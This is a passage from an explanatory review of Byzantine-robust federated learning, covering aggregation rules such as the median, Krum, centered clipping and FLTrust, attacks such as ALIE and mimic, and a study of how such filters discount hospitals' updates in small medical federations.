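| Centered clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The accuracies in the last column make the models look better than they are. According to Karimireddy and colleagues, a model with accuracy below 90% on these data had learned to recognize only the two or three most common digits. Centered clipping avoided this because it shortens unusual updates without discarding them.

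These limits concern the worst case, and Karimireddy and colleagues found that they can sometimes be avoided. If a model is large enough to fit every honest client's data perfectly, all honest gradients shrink to zero as training succeeds. The honest updates become more alike, so attackers stand out, and the model can reach the optimum if the attackers are few enough given the amount of heterogeneity. They consider a perfect fit realistic for modern networks, but it is impossible if two hospitals label identical scans differently, because no model can match both labels.

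### Attacks that hide among honest differences

Heterogeneity also makes attacks harder to detect. In an attack called A Little Is Enough (ALIE), the attackers estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest updates and send a value slightly to one side of the mean. Suppose five honest clients send 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, and two attackers both send 0.7, about one standard deviation below the mean. Honest clients sent more extreme values, so neither attacker looks suspicious. But the median of all seven is 0.8 instead of 1.0, and Krum returns 0.7 because the two identical updates are each other's nearest neighbours. The error in each round is small, but it accumulates because it is always in the same direction.

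The bias also accumulates across parameters. A bias of 0.01 in each of a million parameters moves the model by a distance of 10. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) points out that, in the worst case, the error of the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean exceeds the best achievable error by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of parameters. For a million parameters, that factor is on the order of 1,000.

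Karimireddy and colleagues designed an even less conspicuous attack, called mimic, in which every attacker copies the same honest client. No filter can distinguish the copies from the original by their content. If three honest clients send −1, 0 and 1, and two attackers copy the client that sent 1, the median moves from 0 to 1, while the mean moves only to 0.4. In a digit-recognition test with 25 clients, five of them attackers, accuracy fell to 37% with Krum and 64% with the coordinate-wise median, but still reached 93% with plain averaging.

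Clients can reduce some of the variation that attackers hide in by sending momentum, a running average of their recent gradients. With a typical setting, this averages over about ten gradients, which cancels out much of the randomness within each client. It doesn't reduce the differences between clients' data, such as those between a children's hospital and a cancer clinic.

A rule that resists one attack can fail against another, so its worst result is more informative than its average. Allouah and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 17 clients whose data differed greatly. Four of the clients were Byzantine. The table gives each rule's lowest accuracy across five attacks, alone and after two kinds of preprocessing described below. Averaging reached 98% without attackers, and guessing would give about 10%.

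| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest neighbor mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10% | 36% | 70% |
| Geometric median | 58% | 40% | 75% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19% | 43% | 75% |
| Trimmed mean | 27% | 43% | 79% |

Real attackers may do more damage than the standard attacks in such tests. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025), a software library for testing robust rules, includes versions of ALIE and a related attack that try many strengths and use whichever pushes the result furthest from the mean of the honest updates.

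### Guessing the number of attackers

Krum, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean all require the server to set $f$ in advance, without knowing how many attackers there are. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025) show in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* that the error can be unlimited if the server allows for too few attackers. For example, if two of five clients each send a value of five million and the server trims only the highest and lowest values, one of the two stays in the average.

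If the server guesses too high, the error is limited but larger than necessary. With $f$ actual attackers and a guess of $\hat f$, the lowest achievable coefficient is proportional to

$$\frac{\hat f}{n - f - \hat f} .$$

A server that prepares for seven attackers among 16 clients has a limit of 7/9 even if every client is honest, compared with zero for plain averaging.

Chen and colleagues tested the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients. The attackers sent random numbers, a crude attack that a correctly configured trimmed mean should handle easily.

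| Attackers the server allowed for | No attackers, very different data | No attackers, similar data | Four attackers, very different data | Four attackers, similar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | 80.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 51.9% | 78.3% | 11.5% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 48.5% | 77.9% | 54.6% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 43.4% | 77.9% | 43.7% | 74.0% |

Assuming three attackers when there were four was disastrous. Assuming too many lowered performance by about two percentage points when clients had similar data, but by 22 points when their data were very different. With very different data and four assumed attackers, the model performed better when there really were four than when there were none, probably because the trimming removed mostly the attackers' random numbers instead of honest values.

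*Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) notes that the coordinate-wise and geometric medians don't require an estimate of the number of attackers. But the coordinate-wise median is the same as a trimmed mean that removes as many values as possible from both ends, so the server always discards as many values as it would if attackers made up the largest possible minority.

### What newer rules recover

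Several newer methods are designed to keep more of the information from honest clients. In bucketing, proposed by Karimireddy and colleagues, the server randomly divides the updates into small groups, averages each group and applies a robust rule to the averages. In the example with six clients at 1 and five at −1, many pairs average to 0, close to the true mean. With no attackers, bucketing in groups of two raised accuracy on unevenly distributed digits from 80% to 96% for the coordinate-wise median and from 83% to 97% for the geometric median. Under the mimic attack, bucketing raised the geometric median's accuracy from 79% to 91%.

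However, one attacker contaminates its whole group's average. If five of 20 clients are malicious and each lands in a different pair, half of the ten averages are bad. Groups of two can therefore halve the proportion of attackers that a rule withstands, from one half to one quarter. Allouah and colleagues add that random grouping makes the worst case less reliable. In their tests, bucketing lowered the geometric median's worst result from 58% to 40%.

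The alternative, nearest neighbor mixing, replaces each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates closest to it, including itself. In the five-number example, the four similar updates all become 1.0 and 5.0 becomes 2.025. A robust rule then combines these averages. Mixing lowers the coefficients of Krum and the medians to the same order as the theoretical limit, provided that attackers stay clearly below half of the clients. But the proven bound improves on a rule's original coefficient only if fewer than one client in nine is malicious, so it does not explain the large gains in the table, where four of the 17 clients are attackers. Mixing also cannot beat the two-worlds limit, and in the five-number example the median after mixing is still 1.0.

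Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, start from a weakness of centered clipping. A clipped outlier still pulls on the result, as in the example where 5.0 moved it from 1.0 to 1.04. Many attackers pulling the same way can cause a large error. Their rule looks for the point $v$ with the smallest total penalty, where the penalty for an update at distance $x$ from $v$ is

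$$\phi(x) = \begin{cases} x^2/2 & \text{if } |x| \le \tau \\ \tau^2/2 & \text{if } |x| > \tau . \end{cases}$$

Beyond $\tau$, the penalty stops growing, so the update no longer affects the result. The ideal threshold depends on the mean and variance of the honest updates, which the server doesn't know, so it estimates them from medians. For the five numbers, the median is 1.0 and the median distance from it is 0.1. With one attacker in five, the formula gives a threshold of 0.2, and the rule returns 1.0.

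In tests on digits with seven attackers among 20 clients, the truncated-quadratic rule kept accuracy at or above 91.5% under all six attacks. Accuracy fell as low as 58% with the coordinate-wise median and 10% with a rule equivalent to centered clipping. The truncated-quadratic rule's advantage came from attacks that send large updates, because it is designed to remove such updates. Against ALIE and mimic, the clipping rule did slightly better, reaching 94% and 96% compared with 92% and 94%. The proven coefficient is the same for both rules. The improvement depends on distant updates being malicious. If the update of 5.0 is honest, the truncated-quadratic rule discards all of it, while centered clipping keeps a little.

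Another approach uses a robust rule's result only as a reference. In *H+* (Zuo, Fan and colleagues, 2025), the server compares random segments of each update with the same segments of the reference, keeps the clients that are consistently similar, and averages their full updates. In one test on CIFAR-100 where 20% of clients were random-noise attackers, this raised the median's accuracy from 49% to 55%, and in another from 23% to 54%. Averaging many clients recovers much of the information the median discards, but a client far from the reference is still excluded. The method also needs attackers to be a minority unless the server has a small clean dataset.

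List-decodable learning avoids the majority limit by returning several answers. For the five numbers, the server could return both 1.0 and 1.8 and let each client choose. In *LiD-FL* (Liu, Shan and colleagues, 2025), the server keeps a short list of models. Each round, it sends a random model from the list to a random client, adds the model the client returns, and asks all clients to vote for their favourite. It then drops the model with the fewest votes. If 40% of clients are honest, a list of two models is enough. Each vote is then between three models, and the one with the fewest votes has at most a third of them, so a model that every honest client votes for always survives.

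Liu and colleagues tested LiD-FL with 35 clients, 60% of them malicious, on images of handwritten characters. With a convolutional network, the best model on the list reached at least 71% accuracy under all six attacks. None of four other rules exceeded 33% on five of the attacks, but one did better than LiD-FL on the sixth, random noise. The guarantee assumes that the server knows a minimum proportion of honest clients, that all clients draw their data from the same source, and that the error has a single lowest point, which is generally untrue of neural networks. The assumption of similar data is the most restrictive in practice, because honest clients with different data may prefer different models and split their votes, and a malicious majority can then vote the good models off the list.

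## Three hospital federations: whose data the filters discount

Researchers usually test robust rules by dividing a standard image dataset among 20 to 100 simulated clients. Medical federations are much smaller, and their members differ widely in size. In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) tested the rules on three medical datasets that real institutions had gathered separately, and measured how each institution fared.

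| | Heart disease | Breast cancer | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients | 4 hospitals | 6 regions | 6 centres |
| Largest share of training data | Cleveland, 199 patients (40.9%) | Northeast, 248 patients (28.6%) | Centre 0, 9,930 images (53.4%) |
| Smallest share | Switzerland, 30 patients (6.2%) | Canada, 40 patients (4.6%) | Centre 5, 351 images (1.9%) |
| Score, out of 100 | Accuracy | Pairs of patients ranked in the right order of survival | Accuracy averaged over types of lesion |

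The study covers FedAvg, the six robust rules described above, and Bulyan, which picks candidates with Krum and then trims them parameter by parameter. Malkani ran the rules both with equal weights for all hospitals, which turns FedAvg into a plain average, and with weights proportional to each hospital's amount of data. Each hospital took a turn as the attacker. Including repetitions, this came to 54,214 training runs.

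Some aggregation rules don't work in such small groups. Bulyan needs seven clients to withstand one attacker, so it was never run. Krum and Multi-Krum need five clients under the original proof, which excludes them from the heart federation. With four hospitals, the trimmed mean is identical to the median, and bucketing in pairs would leave only two groups, one of them containing the attacker.

### The cost when everyone is honest

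In the runs below, every hospital was honest, but the server still guarded against one attacker.

| Rule | Heart disease | Breast cancer | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 70.9 | 82.0 | 49.6 |
| Median | 72.8 | 79.2 | 44.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 72.8 | 80.5 | 46.5 |
| Geometric median | 70.1 | 79.7 | 44.2 |
| Krum | – | 69.0 | 23.2 |
| Multi-Krum | – | 81.2 | 48.0 |
| Centered clipping | 73.4 | 81.9 | 49.4 |
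| FedAvg, weighted by data | 74.3 | 82.6 | 54.8 |

Krum did worst because it uses one client's update per round and often picks a poor one. On skin lesions it never picked centre 0, which has more than half of the images. On breast cancer it picked Canada, with 40 patients, in almost three rounds out of four.

The other rules lowered scores much less. On heart disease, the median beat the plain average and also raised the worst-served hospital's score from 66.6 to 69.8. A likely reason is that a plain average gives Switzerland's 30 patients as much influence as Cleveland's 199, and the median reduces Switzerland's influence. FedAvg, which reduces it further, did even better on average.

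Centered clipping barely lowered scores on breast cancer and skin lesions and raised them by 2.5 points on heart disease, but Malkani set the clipping radius from the typical distance of honest updates, which a server under attack could only estimate. Yang, Shi and Li (2025) proved more generally, in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, that a rule's worst-case error without attackers grows with the number of attackers it can tolerate.

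### Small hospitals are not always the ones that lose

Malkani also measured each hospital's influence on the combined update, where 1 means an equal share. Under the median, Switzerland's influence on the heart model was 0.49. On skin lesions, the largest hospital, centre 0, had the least influence, at 0.48, while the smallest had about 1.5.

In all three federations, the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and centered clipping tended to give a hospital less influence the further its update lay from the others. In the heart disease federation, Switzerland's updates were the most distant, while in the breast cancer and skin lesion federations, the larger institutions' updates tended to be further away. Each federation has only four to six clients, so these correlations are a weak basis for generalising, but they do show that filters don't always disadvantage the smallest member.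 On skin lesions, the geometric median raised accuracy at the smallest centre from 77% to 91%, while the score over all patients fell by more than five points.

A hospital therefore can't predict from its size whether a filter will discount its updates. It would have to compare them with the other hospitals' updates, which it can't see.

### How weights can make one hospital a dictator

Giving larger hospitals more weight inside the filter, which seems reasonable because they have more evidence, can let one hospital determine the result. A weighted median sorts the values for a parameter and takes the one at which the running total of the weights reaches half. If centre 0 has 53.4% of the weight, the weighted median is always the value it sent, because the other five centres add up to only 46.6% and the total passes half only when centre 0 is included.

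The weighted geometric median has the same flaw. Moving the result one unit away from centre 0's update adds 0.534 to the weighted sum of distances. Even a move straight towards every other centre's update subtracts only 0.466, so the sum is smallest at centre 0's update.

Malkani calls this a dictatorship, and it harmed the other centres even when centre 0 was honest. Centre 1's accuracy was 74% under FedAvg and 43% under the weighted median. Under most attacks by centre 0, the model did no better than guessing.

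A hospital can also lose all its influence when no hospital has a majority of the data. On heart disease, any two of the three larger hospitals together have more than half of the data, so the weighted median is always the middle value of those three. Switzerland therefore had no influence. FedAvg has a milder form of this problem, in which the shared model mostly reflects the dominant clients. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) calls this aggregation bias. Weighting the average by the amount of data raised the overall heart score from 70.9 to 74.3 but lowered the worst-served hospital's score from 66.6 to 63.0.

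Malkani recommends filtering with equal weights and applying the data weights only to the updates that remain. With Multi-Krum, an attack by centre 0 then lowered the score by only 1.7 points, and the score without an attacker was 52.7, close to FedAvg's 54.8. But Multi-Krum then left out centre 3 completely, and the worst-served centre scored 39.8 instead of 48.8. All these weights also depend on the patient numbers hospitals report. Malkani assumed these were accurate, but a malicious hospital could exaggerate its number.

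### Separating lost data from sabotage

When a large hospital attacks, the federation suffers twice. It receives harmful updates, and it no longer receives the honest ones that the hospital would otherwise have sent. Even a perfect filter can only prevent the harm from the first. To separate the two effects, Malkani trained each model a third time with the attacker simply absent. If $M$ is the score on the honest hospitals' patients, then

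$$M_{\text{attacked}} - M_{\text{clean}} = \underbrace{(M_{\text{absent}} - M_{\text{clean}})}_{\text{lost data}} + \underbrace{(M_{\text{attacked}} - M_{\text{absent}})}_{\text{attack damage}} .$$

The absent hospital still drew the random numbers it would have used to select patients. The remaining hospitals therefore trained on the same patients in the same order in all three runs, except under a random-noise attack, which draws random numbers of its own.

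The table shows the change in points when the largest client attacks, listing the effect of the lost data first and the damage from the attack second. It omits the hidden attack described below because that attack copies part of the attacker's honest update, which restores some of the lost data.

| Rule | Heart disease, Cleveland | Breast cancer, Northeast | Skin lesions, centre 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
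| Plain average | −8.2, −7.2 | −3.8, −18.8 | −10.6, −8.5 |
| FedAvg | −1.9, −15.7 | −3.5, −25.8 | −15.9, −17.6 |
| Median | −19.1, +0.3 | −4.4, −3.6 | −7.5, −3.8 |
| Weighted median | −4.5, −4.3 | −4.7, −7.9 | −11.4, −25.1 |
| Centered clipping | −19.0, −1.2 | −3.7, −8.7 | −10.4, −2.9 |
| Weighted centered clipping | −3.1, −11.1 | −3.5, −14.1 | −15.6, −16.1 |

When Cleveland attacked under the median, the model lost 19.1 points because it lacked Cleveland's data, and the attack had no measurable effect. Malkani concludes that the filter worked, and that an engineer without a control to separate the two effects might wrongly discard the filter.

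That is correct about the attack, but losing Cleveland's data did not make the 19.1-point loss unavoidable. With the same three hospitals left, the plain average lost 8.2 points and FedAvg lost 1.9. Most of the median's loss must come from how it combined those three hospitals' values. The server still guarded against one attacker, so for each parameter it used one honest value and ignored two. In total, the median lost 18.8 points when Cleveland attacked, while FedAvg, which has no protection, lost 17.6.

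The results are similar for the heart federation as a whole. Averaged over all attackers and attacks, the robust rules with equal weights scored between 64.1 and 65.0, compared with 64.3 for the plain average. No hospital there had a majority, and robust rules did better with data weights. An average attack then lowered the scores of the median, the geometric median and centered clipping by less than five points, compared with 7.6 for FedAvg.

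Filtering was clearly worthwhile in the other two federations. When the Northeast attacked the breast cancer model, the model lost 8.0 points in total with the median and 29.3 with FedAvg. When centre 0 attacked the skin lesion model, the losses were 11.3 points with the median and 33.5 with FedAvg.

### A hidden attack on the worst-served hospital

One attack, a version of ALIE, harmed some hospitals more under a filter than under a plain average. ALIE hides malicious updates within the differences among honest clients' updates. With so few clients, the original formula gives the exact mean, which is harmless to send, so Malkani's attacker sent values one standard deviation from the mean instead.

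On heart disease, this was the mildest attack on average. The score of the worst-served honest hospital fell by only 0.3 points under the plain average, but by 9.5 under the median and 8.6 under the geometric median. The attacker sends nothing extreme and has only a quarter of the weight in a plain average of four, but under the median it can shift the middle value of every parameter. A server that checks only the overall score could miss this, so Malkani recommends tracking each hospital's score separately.

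### The price of staying out

A hospital that distrusts the server or dislikes its filter can leave. To estimate how much accuracy it would lose, Malkani took models trained without a hospital's data and tested them on that hospital's own patients. For heart disease, accuracy on Hungary's patients was up to 34 points lower when Hungary stayed out. The largest drops were 15 points for breast cancer and 42 for skin lesions.

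These figures show what a hospital loses by using the others' model without contributing to it. A hospital that leaves might instead train its own model, but Malkani did not test that option. With 172 patients to learn from, Hungary might do better with its own model than with one trained entirely on other hospitals' patients.

Under the weighted median on skin lesions, centres 1 to 5 lost at most 0.7 points by staying out. Malkani takes this to mean that they gained nothing from participating. They could still benefit from centre 0's model, but sending their own updates exposed their data to the server and gave them nothing in return.

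### How reliable the numbers are

Malkani is the study's only author, but the work is unusually easy to check. The code and all the results are public, dated records show which settings were fixed in advance, and the heart disease results match earlier published ones almost exactly.

The main weakness is that the test sets are small. Switzerland has 16 test patients, so one patient changes its accuracy by more than six points. Only 32 patients in the breast cancer test sets died, four of them in the South, where leaving the federation appeared to improve the score by up to 17 points. Malkani declines to interpret that result. The study's margins of error cover variation across 20 repetitions with different random numbers, but not how scores might vary with different patients.

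All three models are also linear. For skin lesions, Malkani trained only the last layer of an image network, which made thousands of runs feasible. Larger networks may produce updates that differ in other ways, and a different hospital might then be the outlier. A centre with most of the weight dictates the result whatever the model, because this follows from arithmetic.

### Fairness in other experiments

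Researchers who design robust rules have acknowledged that these rules may disadvantage some participants. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) warns in its impact statement that filtering "may inadvertently discard minority perspectives". In *BOBA* (2022), models trained with the median or Krum failed completely on some classes even without an attacker.

Rance and Svoboda (2025), in *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?*, show the mechanism in a toy example where six honest clients learn the logical function OR. One combination of inputs occurs only in the sixth client's data. Both Krum and the trimmed mean treated that client as malicious, and the model's accuracy on that client's data fell from 100% to 50%. The effect was small on real census data, where the gap in accuracy between common and uncommon records grew by about two percentage points with the trimmed mean and half a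 point with Krum.

Training without a filter can be much less fair than training with one. In the same census task, an attacker tried to make the model worse for people recorded as female. The gap in accuracy grew by 53 points under plain averaging but by less than two with the trimmed mean, and it shrank slightly with Krum. *Fairis* (2026) cautions that an attacker can also design an unfair update within the normal range of honest ones, which a distance-based filter would not detect.

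Some training methods try to make the model fairer by giving more influence to clients it serves badly. In one common method, each client multiplies its update by its own error, so a client with twice the error sends an update twice as long. A filter that removes the longest updates can therefore mistake badly served clients for attackers. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *FUSE* that such a filter rejected 22% to 36% of updates from the worst-served fifth of honest clients. Their own filter preserved 84% of honest clients' fairness weight, but this fell to 61% when they removed all the attackers and left the server assuming there were four. The model's accuracy hardly changed, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

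Zheng, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *FairMean*, tested ten clients with very different pictures, two of which had wrong labels. With fairness weights and a trimmed mean, accuracy for the worst-served honest client was 0.5% or 9%, depending on how the labels were wrong. With FedAvg it was 38% or 33%. A filter based on the length of updates did better than both, at 51% and 41%, so filtering does not always hurt the worst-served client. Zheng and colleagues' own method averages all the updates but limits the extra weight. It multiplies the gradient of a client with error $z$ by

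$$1 + \kappa\,\frac{z}{z+\tau} .$$

If $\kappa$ and $\tau$ are both 1, an error of 1 gives a weight of 1.5, and the weight never exceeds 2, however large the error. The worst-served client then reached 52% and 51%. But this protects only against clients that have wrong labels and otherwise follow the protocol.

Sun and colleagues' filter handles arbitrary updates better. In three of their four tasks, it rejected less than 2% of the updates from the worst-served honest clients and at least 96% of the malicious updates. Unlike the rules in Malkani's study, it requires the server to have 20 clean, labelled examples per class, which show what an honest update for each class looks like.

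## FLTrust: judging updates against a small clean dataset

A server with some clean examples of its own can train on them as if it were a client, then check which updates agree with the result. It therefore doesn't have to rely on comparing updates with one another. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) introduced the best-known aggregation rule of this kind, *FLTrust*, and called the server's examples the root dataset.

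### How FLTrust combines updates

While the clients train, the server trains a copy of the same model on its root dataset, which gives it an update of its own, $g_0$. It scores each client's update $g_i$ by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two updates point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. The similarity is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. The server sets negative values to zero, so the score is

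$$t_i = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{\langle g_i, g_0\rangle}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_0\rVert}\right).$$

It then stretches or shrinks every update to the length of its own and averages them, weighted by their scores:

$$g = \frac{1}{\sum_j t_j}\,\sum_i t_i\,\frac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\,g_i .$$

Finally, it multiplies $g$ by a learning rate and adds it to the model.

Suppose the model has two parameters and the server's own update is (1, 0).

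| Client's update | Cosine similarity | Score | Update after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 0.95 | 0.95 | (0.95, 0.32) |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 0 | (0, 1) |
| (−4, 0) | −1 | 0 | (−1, 0) |

Only the first client counts, so the result is (0.95, 0.32). A plain average would give (−0.33, 1), which moves the first parameter the wrong way if the server's data are right. The third client is probably malicious, but the second is harder to judge. Its update is at a right angle to the server's, so the root dataset contains no evidence for or against it. It could come from an attacker, or from an honest hospital that treats a disease the root dataset lacks. FLTrust gives it no weight in either case.

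The combined update is never longer than the server's own, and it always points at least partly in the same direction. Attackers therefore can't move the model far in one round or directly against the server's update, but they can still push it sideways. If the third client had sent (1, −1), its score would have been 0.71 and the result (0.85, −0.12). The second parameter would then have moved down instead of up, and the client that sent (0, 2) would have had zero weight.

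The formula also leaves out how much data each client has, so a hospital with 30 patients can count as much as one with 199. If every score is zero, the formula divides by zero, so Perifanis and Pavlidis have the server apply its own update instead.

Cao and colleagues proved a limit on the error that holds for any number of malicious clients, assuming that the root dataset and all the clients' data come from the same source. The limit grows with the square root of the ratio of parameters to root examples, which is 100 for a million parameters and 100 examples. The proof is also loose, because even with a perfect root dataset, its first step allows a combined update that points in exactly the wrong direction, which FLTrust's rule prevents. The experiments are better evidence that FLTrust works.

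### What the original experiments found

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on six datasets, with only 100 root examples. For CIFAR-10 they simulated 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and made the data uneven by sending half of each class's pictures to its own group of ten clients. The table shows the share of test pictures each model misclassified. The Trim attack targets the trimmed mean and the median by pushing parameters in the opposite direction from honest updates. In the adaptive attack, the attackers know everything, including the server's own update, and optimise their updates against FLTrust.

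| CIFAR-10 | FedAvg | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, no attack | 16% | 54% | 24% | 25% | 18% |
| Error, Trim attack | 81% | 51% | 72% | 75% | 20% |
| Error, adaptive attack | 90% | 58% | 69% | 82% | 20% |
| Success rate of a backdoor | 100% | 7% | 96% | 96% | 2% |

With FLTrust, accuracy fell by two percentage points when nobody attacked and by another two under the worst attack. Cao and colleagues gave Krum and the trimmed mean the exact number of attackers. FLTrust doesn't need that number or an honest majority. Under adaptive attacks, its error stayed close to that of FedAvg without attackers when 40% to 60% of clients were malicious, depending on the dataset.

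Both safeguards in the formula were necessary. On unevenly distributed handwritten digits, FLTrust's error without an attack was 5%. When Cao and colleagues kept the negative scores, the error rose to 28% without an attack and to at least 90% under every attack. When they left out the rescaling, the backdoor attack, which relies on very long updates, raised the error to 94%. Including the server's own update in the average with a score of 1 raised the error to 7% without an attack and to 94% under the adaptive attack.

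Since the server has clean data, it could train on that data alone and ignore the clients. On the same digits, this gave an error of 21%, four times as high as with the clients. *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (2026) reports a similar gap for a larger image network. Training on 100 trusted images alone reached an accuracy of at most 29%, and training on 1,500 reached 61%. A federated method that used the same images to judge updates reached 89% with 100 images and 91% with 1,500, even though 60% of its clients were malicious. All the clients in that test had similar data.

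FLTrust's reported CIFAR-10 results may be overstated. Rassou and Gonzalez (2026), in *FoggyTrust*, could not reproduce them, even starting from an implementation by one of FLTrust's main authors. They suspect that the original experiments started from a pretrained model or used a preprocessing step that the FLTrust paper doesn't mention.

### When the root dataset is unrepresentative

In the tests above, the root dataset had the same mixture of classes as the clients' combined data. Cao and colleagues also tried root datasets in which one class was overrepresented. The table gives the errors for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and for images of colorectal tissue, which have eight. In the first column, no class is overrepresented.

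| Share of one class in the root dataset | Normal | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 18% | 18% | 18% | 21% | 90% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, adaptive attack | 20% | 20% | 27% | 68% | 90% | 90% |
| Tissue, no attack | 10% | 10% | 11% | 13% | 13% | 89% |
| Tissue, adaptive attack | 13% | 14% | 14% | 89% | 89% | 89% |

An error of about 90% is no better than guessing. FLTrust tolerated a moderate imbalance but failed abruptly beyond that. The tissue results are more worrying because, with a share of 60%, the model performed almost normally until someone attacked it. An operator who tested the system only with honest clients would have seen an error of 13% and had little reason to suspect the root dataset. *XFED* (2026) found the same pattern on a dataset of purchases, where a more imbalanced root dataset reduced accuracy even without an attack and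 made attacks more damaging.

The root dataset has this much influence because it determines the direction the server compares every client's update with. If the server's own update in the earlier example had been (0, 1), the client that sent (0, 2) would have had the highest score, and the same three clients would have produced a result of (0.23, 0.84) instead of (0.95, 0.32).

Rassou and Gonzalez tested FLTrust on real differences between clients, using pictures from wildlife cameras in a semi-desert, a savanna and a grassland, with ten clients for each. Under the Trim attack, FLTrust's accuracy fell from 64% to 43%. Their own method, FoggyTrust, gives each region its own root dataset, applies FLTrust within the region and then averages the three results. Its accuracy fell only from 65% to 60%. But plain FedAvg did better than both, with and without attackers, so on these pictures filtering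 lowered accuracy more than the attacks it was meant to stop. They trained for only 200 rounds and had no earlier results on these data to check theirs against.

Separate root datasets also require more clean data. With ten groups of clients and 100 root examples for each, FoggyTrust recognised 96% of handwritten digits. With 100 examples split evenly among the groups, it recognised 79%.

### Where clean data could come from

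Clients usually use federated learning because nobody may collect their data, so it is awkward to require the server to hold a representative sample. Cao and colleagues reply that 100 examples are cheap to collect. They say that Google had its employees type on Gboard to create a root dataset, and a company can pay people to label digits. This works for tasks that anyone can perform, but a technology company's employees may not type like the public, and they can't produce scans of a rare tumour.

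*Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists other sources of clean data: data the server already has, data that belong to an institution, and samples that people have agreed to share. Perifanis and Pavlidis note that a provider that has already trained a model on clean data can keep some of them. In their experiment, the provider kept 1,000 pictures, 100 for each class. But clients are often valuable because they have data the provider lacked, which its old data would not cover.

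Alternatively, one client could act as the server and use its own data, as Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*. Hospitals could do this without sharing any records. But the hospital acting as the server would receive the other hospitals' updates and judge them against data from its own patients. In the heart disease federation described earlier, where Switzerland's updates were already the most distant, a root dataset from Cleveland would probably give Switzerland little weight.

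*GuardFed* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) enlarges a small root dataset with synthetic examples. The server scores each client on how far it deviates from a model trained on these data and on whether its model treats groups such as men and women equally. It then averages only the updates that score above a threshold. Synthetic examples can compensate for having few real ones, but a generator trained only on the root dataset can't produce examples of a disease that was never in it.

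Researchers mostly avoid the problem in their experiments by taking the root data from the same collection as the clients' data. The root datasets have also grown. Xiao and colleagues use 3,000 examples by default. Kritharakis and colleagues give the server about 5,000 CIFAR-10 images for judging updates, as many as each of their ten clients trains on. They don't report how well a model trained on those images alone would perform.

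### Why clients cannot check the root dataset

A client doesn't see the root dataset, the server's update or its own trust score, so a hospital could send updates for months without learning that the server gave them no weight.

This makes the root dataset easy for a malicious server to exploit. If its operator chose data that produced the update (−1, 0) in the earlier example, only the third client's update would count, and the server would still have followed the formula. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if an insider poisons the root dataset. They propose that the service provider collect the data itself, which doesn't help clients who distrust the provider.

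The operator could publish the root dataset. Clients could then look for missing diagnoses and compute their own scores. Attackers could also compute the server's update, but in the original tests FLTrust withstood adaptive attackers who already knew it, as long as the root dataset was representative. Publishing the dataset would not prove that the server had used it or had applied the same rule to other clients. Most medical records also could not be published.

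FLTrust does not keep clients' updates confidential from the server either, because the server reads every update to score it. Some newer systems compute the similarity on encrypted updates instead.

### Testing the models instead of their direction

A server with clean data can also judge a client's model by its error on those data. The clustering method of Kritharakis and colleagues computes this error for every client's model, divides the clients into a low-error and a high-error group, and averages the models in the low-error group. It requires only an honest server and one honest client. With five of ten clients training on wrong labels, it reached 65% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 32% for plain averaging. Multi-Krum did equally well on CIFAR-10 but reached only 50% on handwritten digits, where the clustering method reached 98%.

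The method always makes two groups, even if every client is honest. If four honest hospitals have errors of 0.30, 0.32, 0.35 and 0.60, it leaves out the hospital with 0.60. This did almost no harm in the experiments, where all clients had similar data, but Kritharakis and colleagues have not yet tested the method on clients whose data differ.

In *FedGreed* (Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues, 2025), the server ranks the models by their error on the trusted data and starts with the best one. It adds the next model to the average if that lowers the error, and stops at the first model that doesn't. If the best model has an error of 0.50, the average of the best two 0.42, the best three 0.40 and the best four 0.90, the server uses the best three.

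FedGreed worked well against wrong labels. When clients' data differed moderately and eight of ten clients were malicious, it reached 52% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while none of the five rules without clean data exceeded 10%. It failed when clients had very different data and attackers added random noise. With only three attackers, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 10%, the same as guessing. On pictures of clothes it was 19%, compared with 80% for Multi-Krum, which uses no clean data but was given the number of attackers.

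Kritharakis and colleagues attribute the failure to the honest clients' own models. A client that has seen mostly one or two classes trains a model that does badly on the server's balanced data, sometimes as badly as a model full of noise. The server can then pick the noisy model as the best. They call this vulnerability rare, but clients in federated learning often have very different data. They also didn't compare either method with FLTrust.

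### Correcting updates instead of discarding them

BR-DRAG, the method of Xiao and colleagues, is an attempt to save honest clients like the one that sent (0, 2). The server computes a reference update $r$ from its root dataset, just as in FLTrust. It then mixes each client's rescaled update with $r$, using more of $r$ the less the two agree:

$$v_i = (1-\lambda_i)\,\frac{\lVert r\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\,g_i + \lambda_i\, r, \qquad \lambda_i = c\,(1-\cos(g_i, r)).$$

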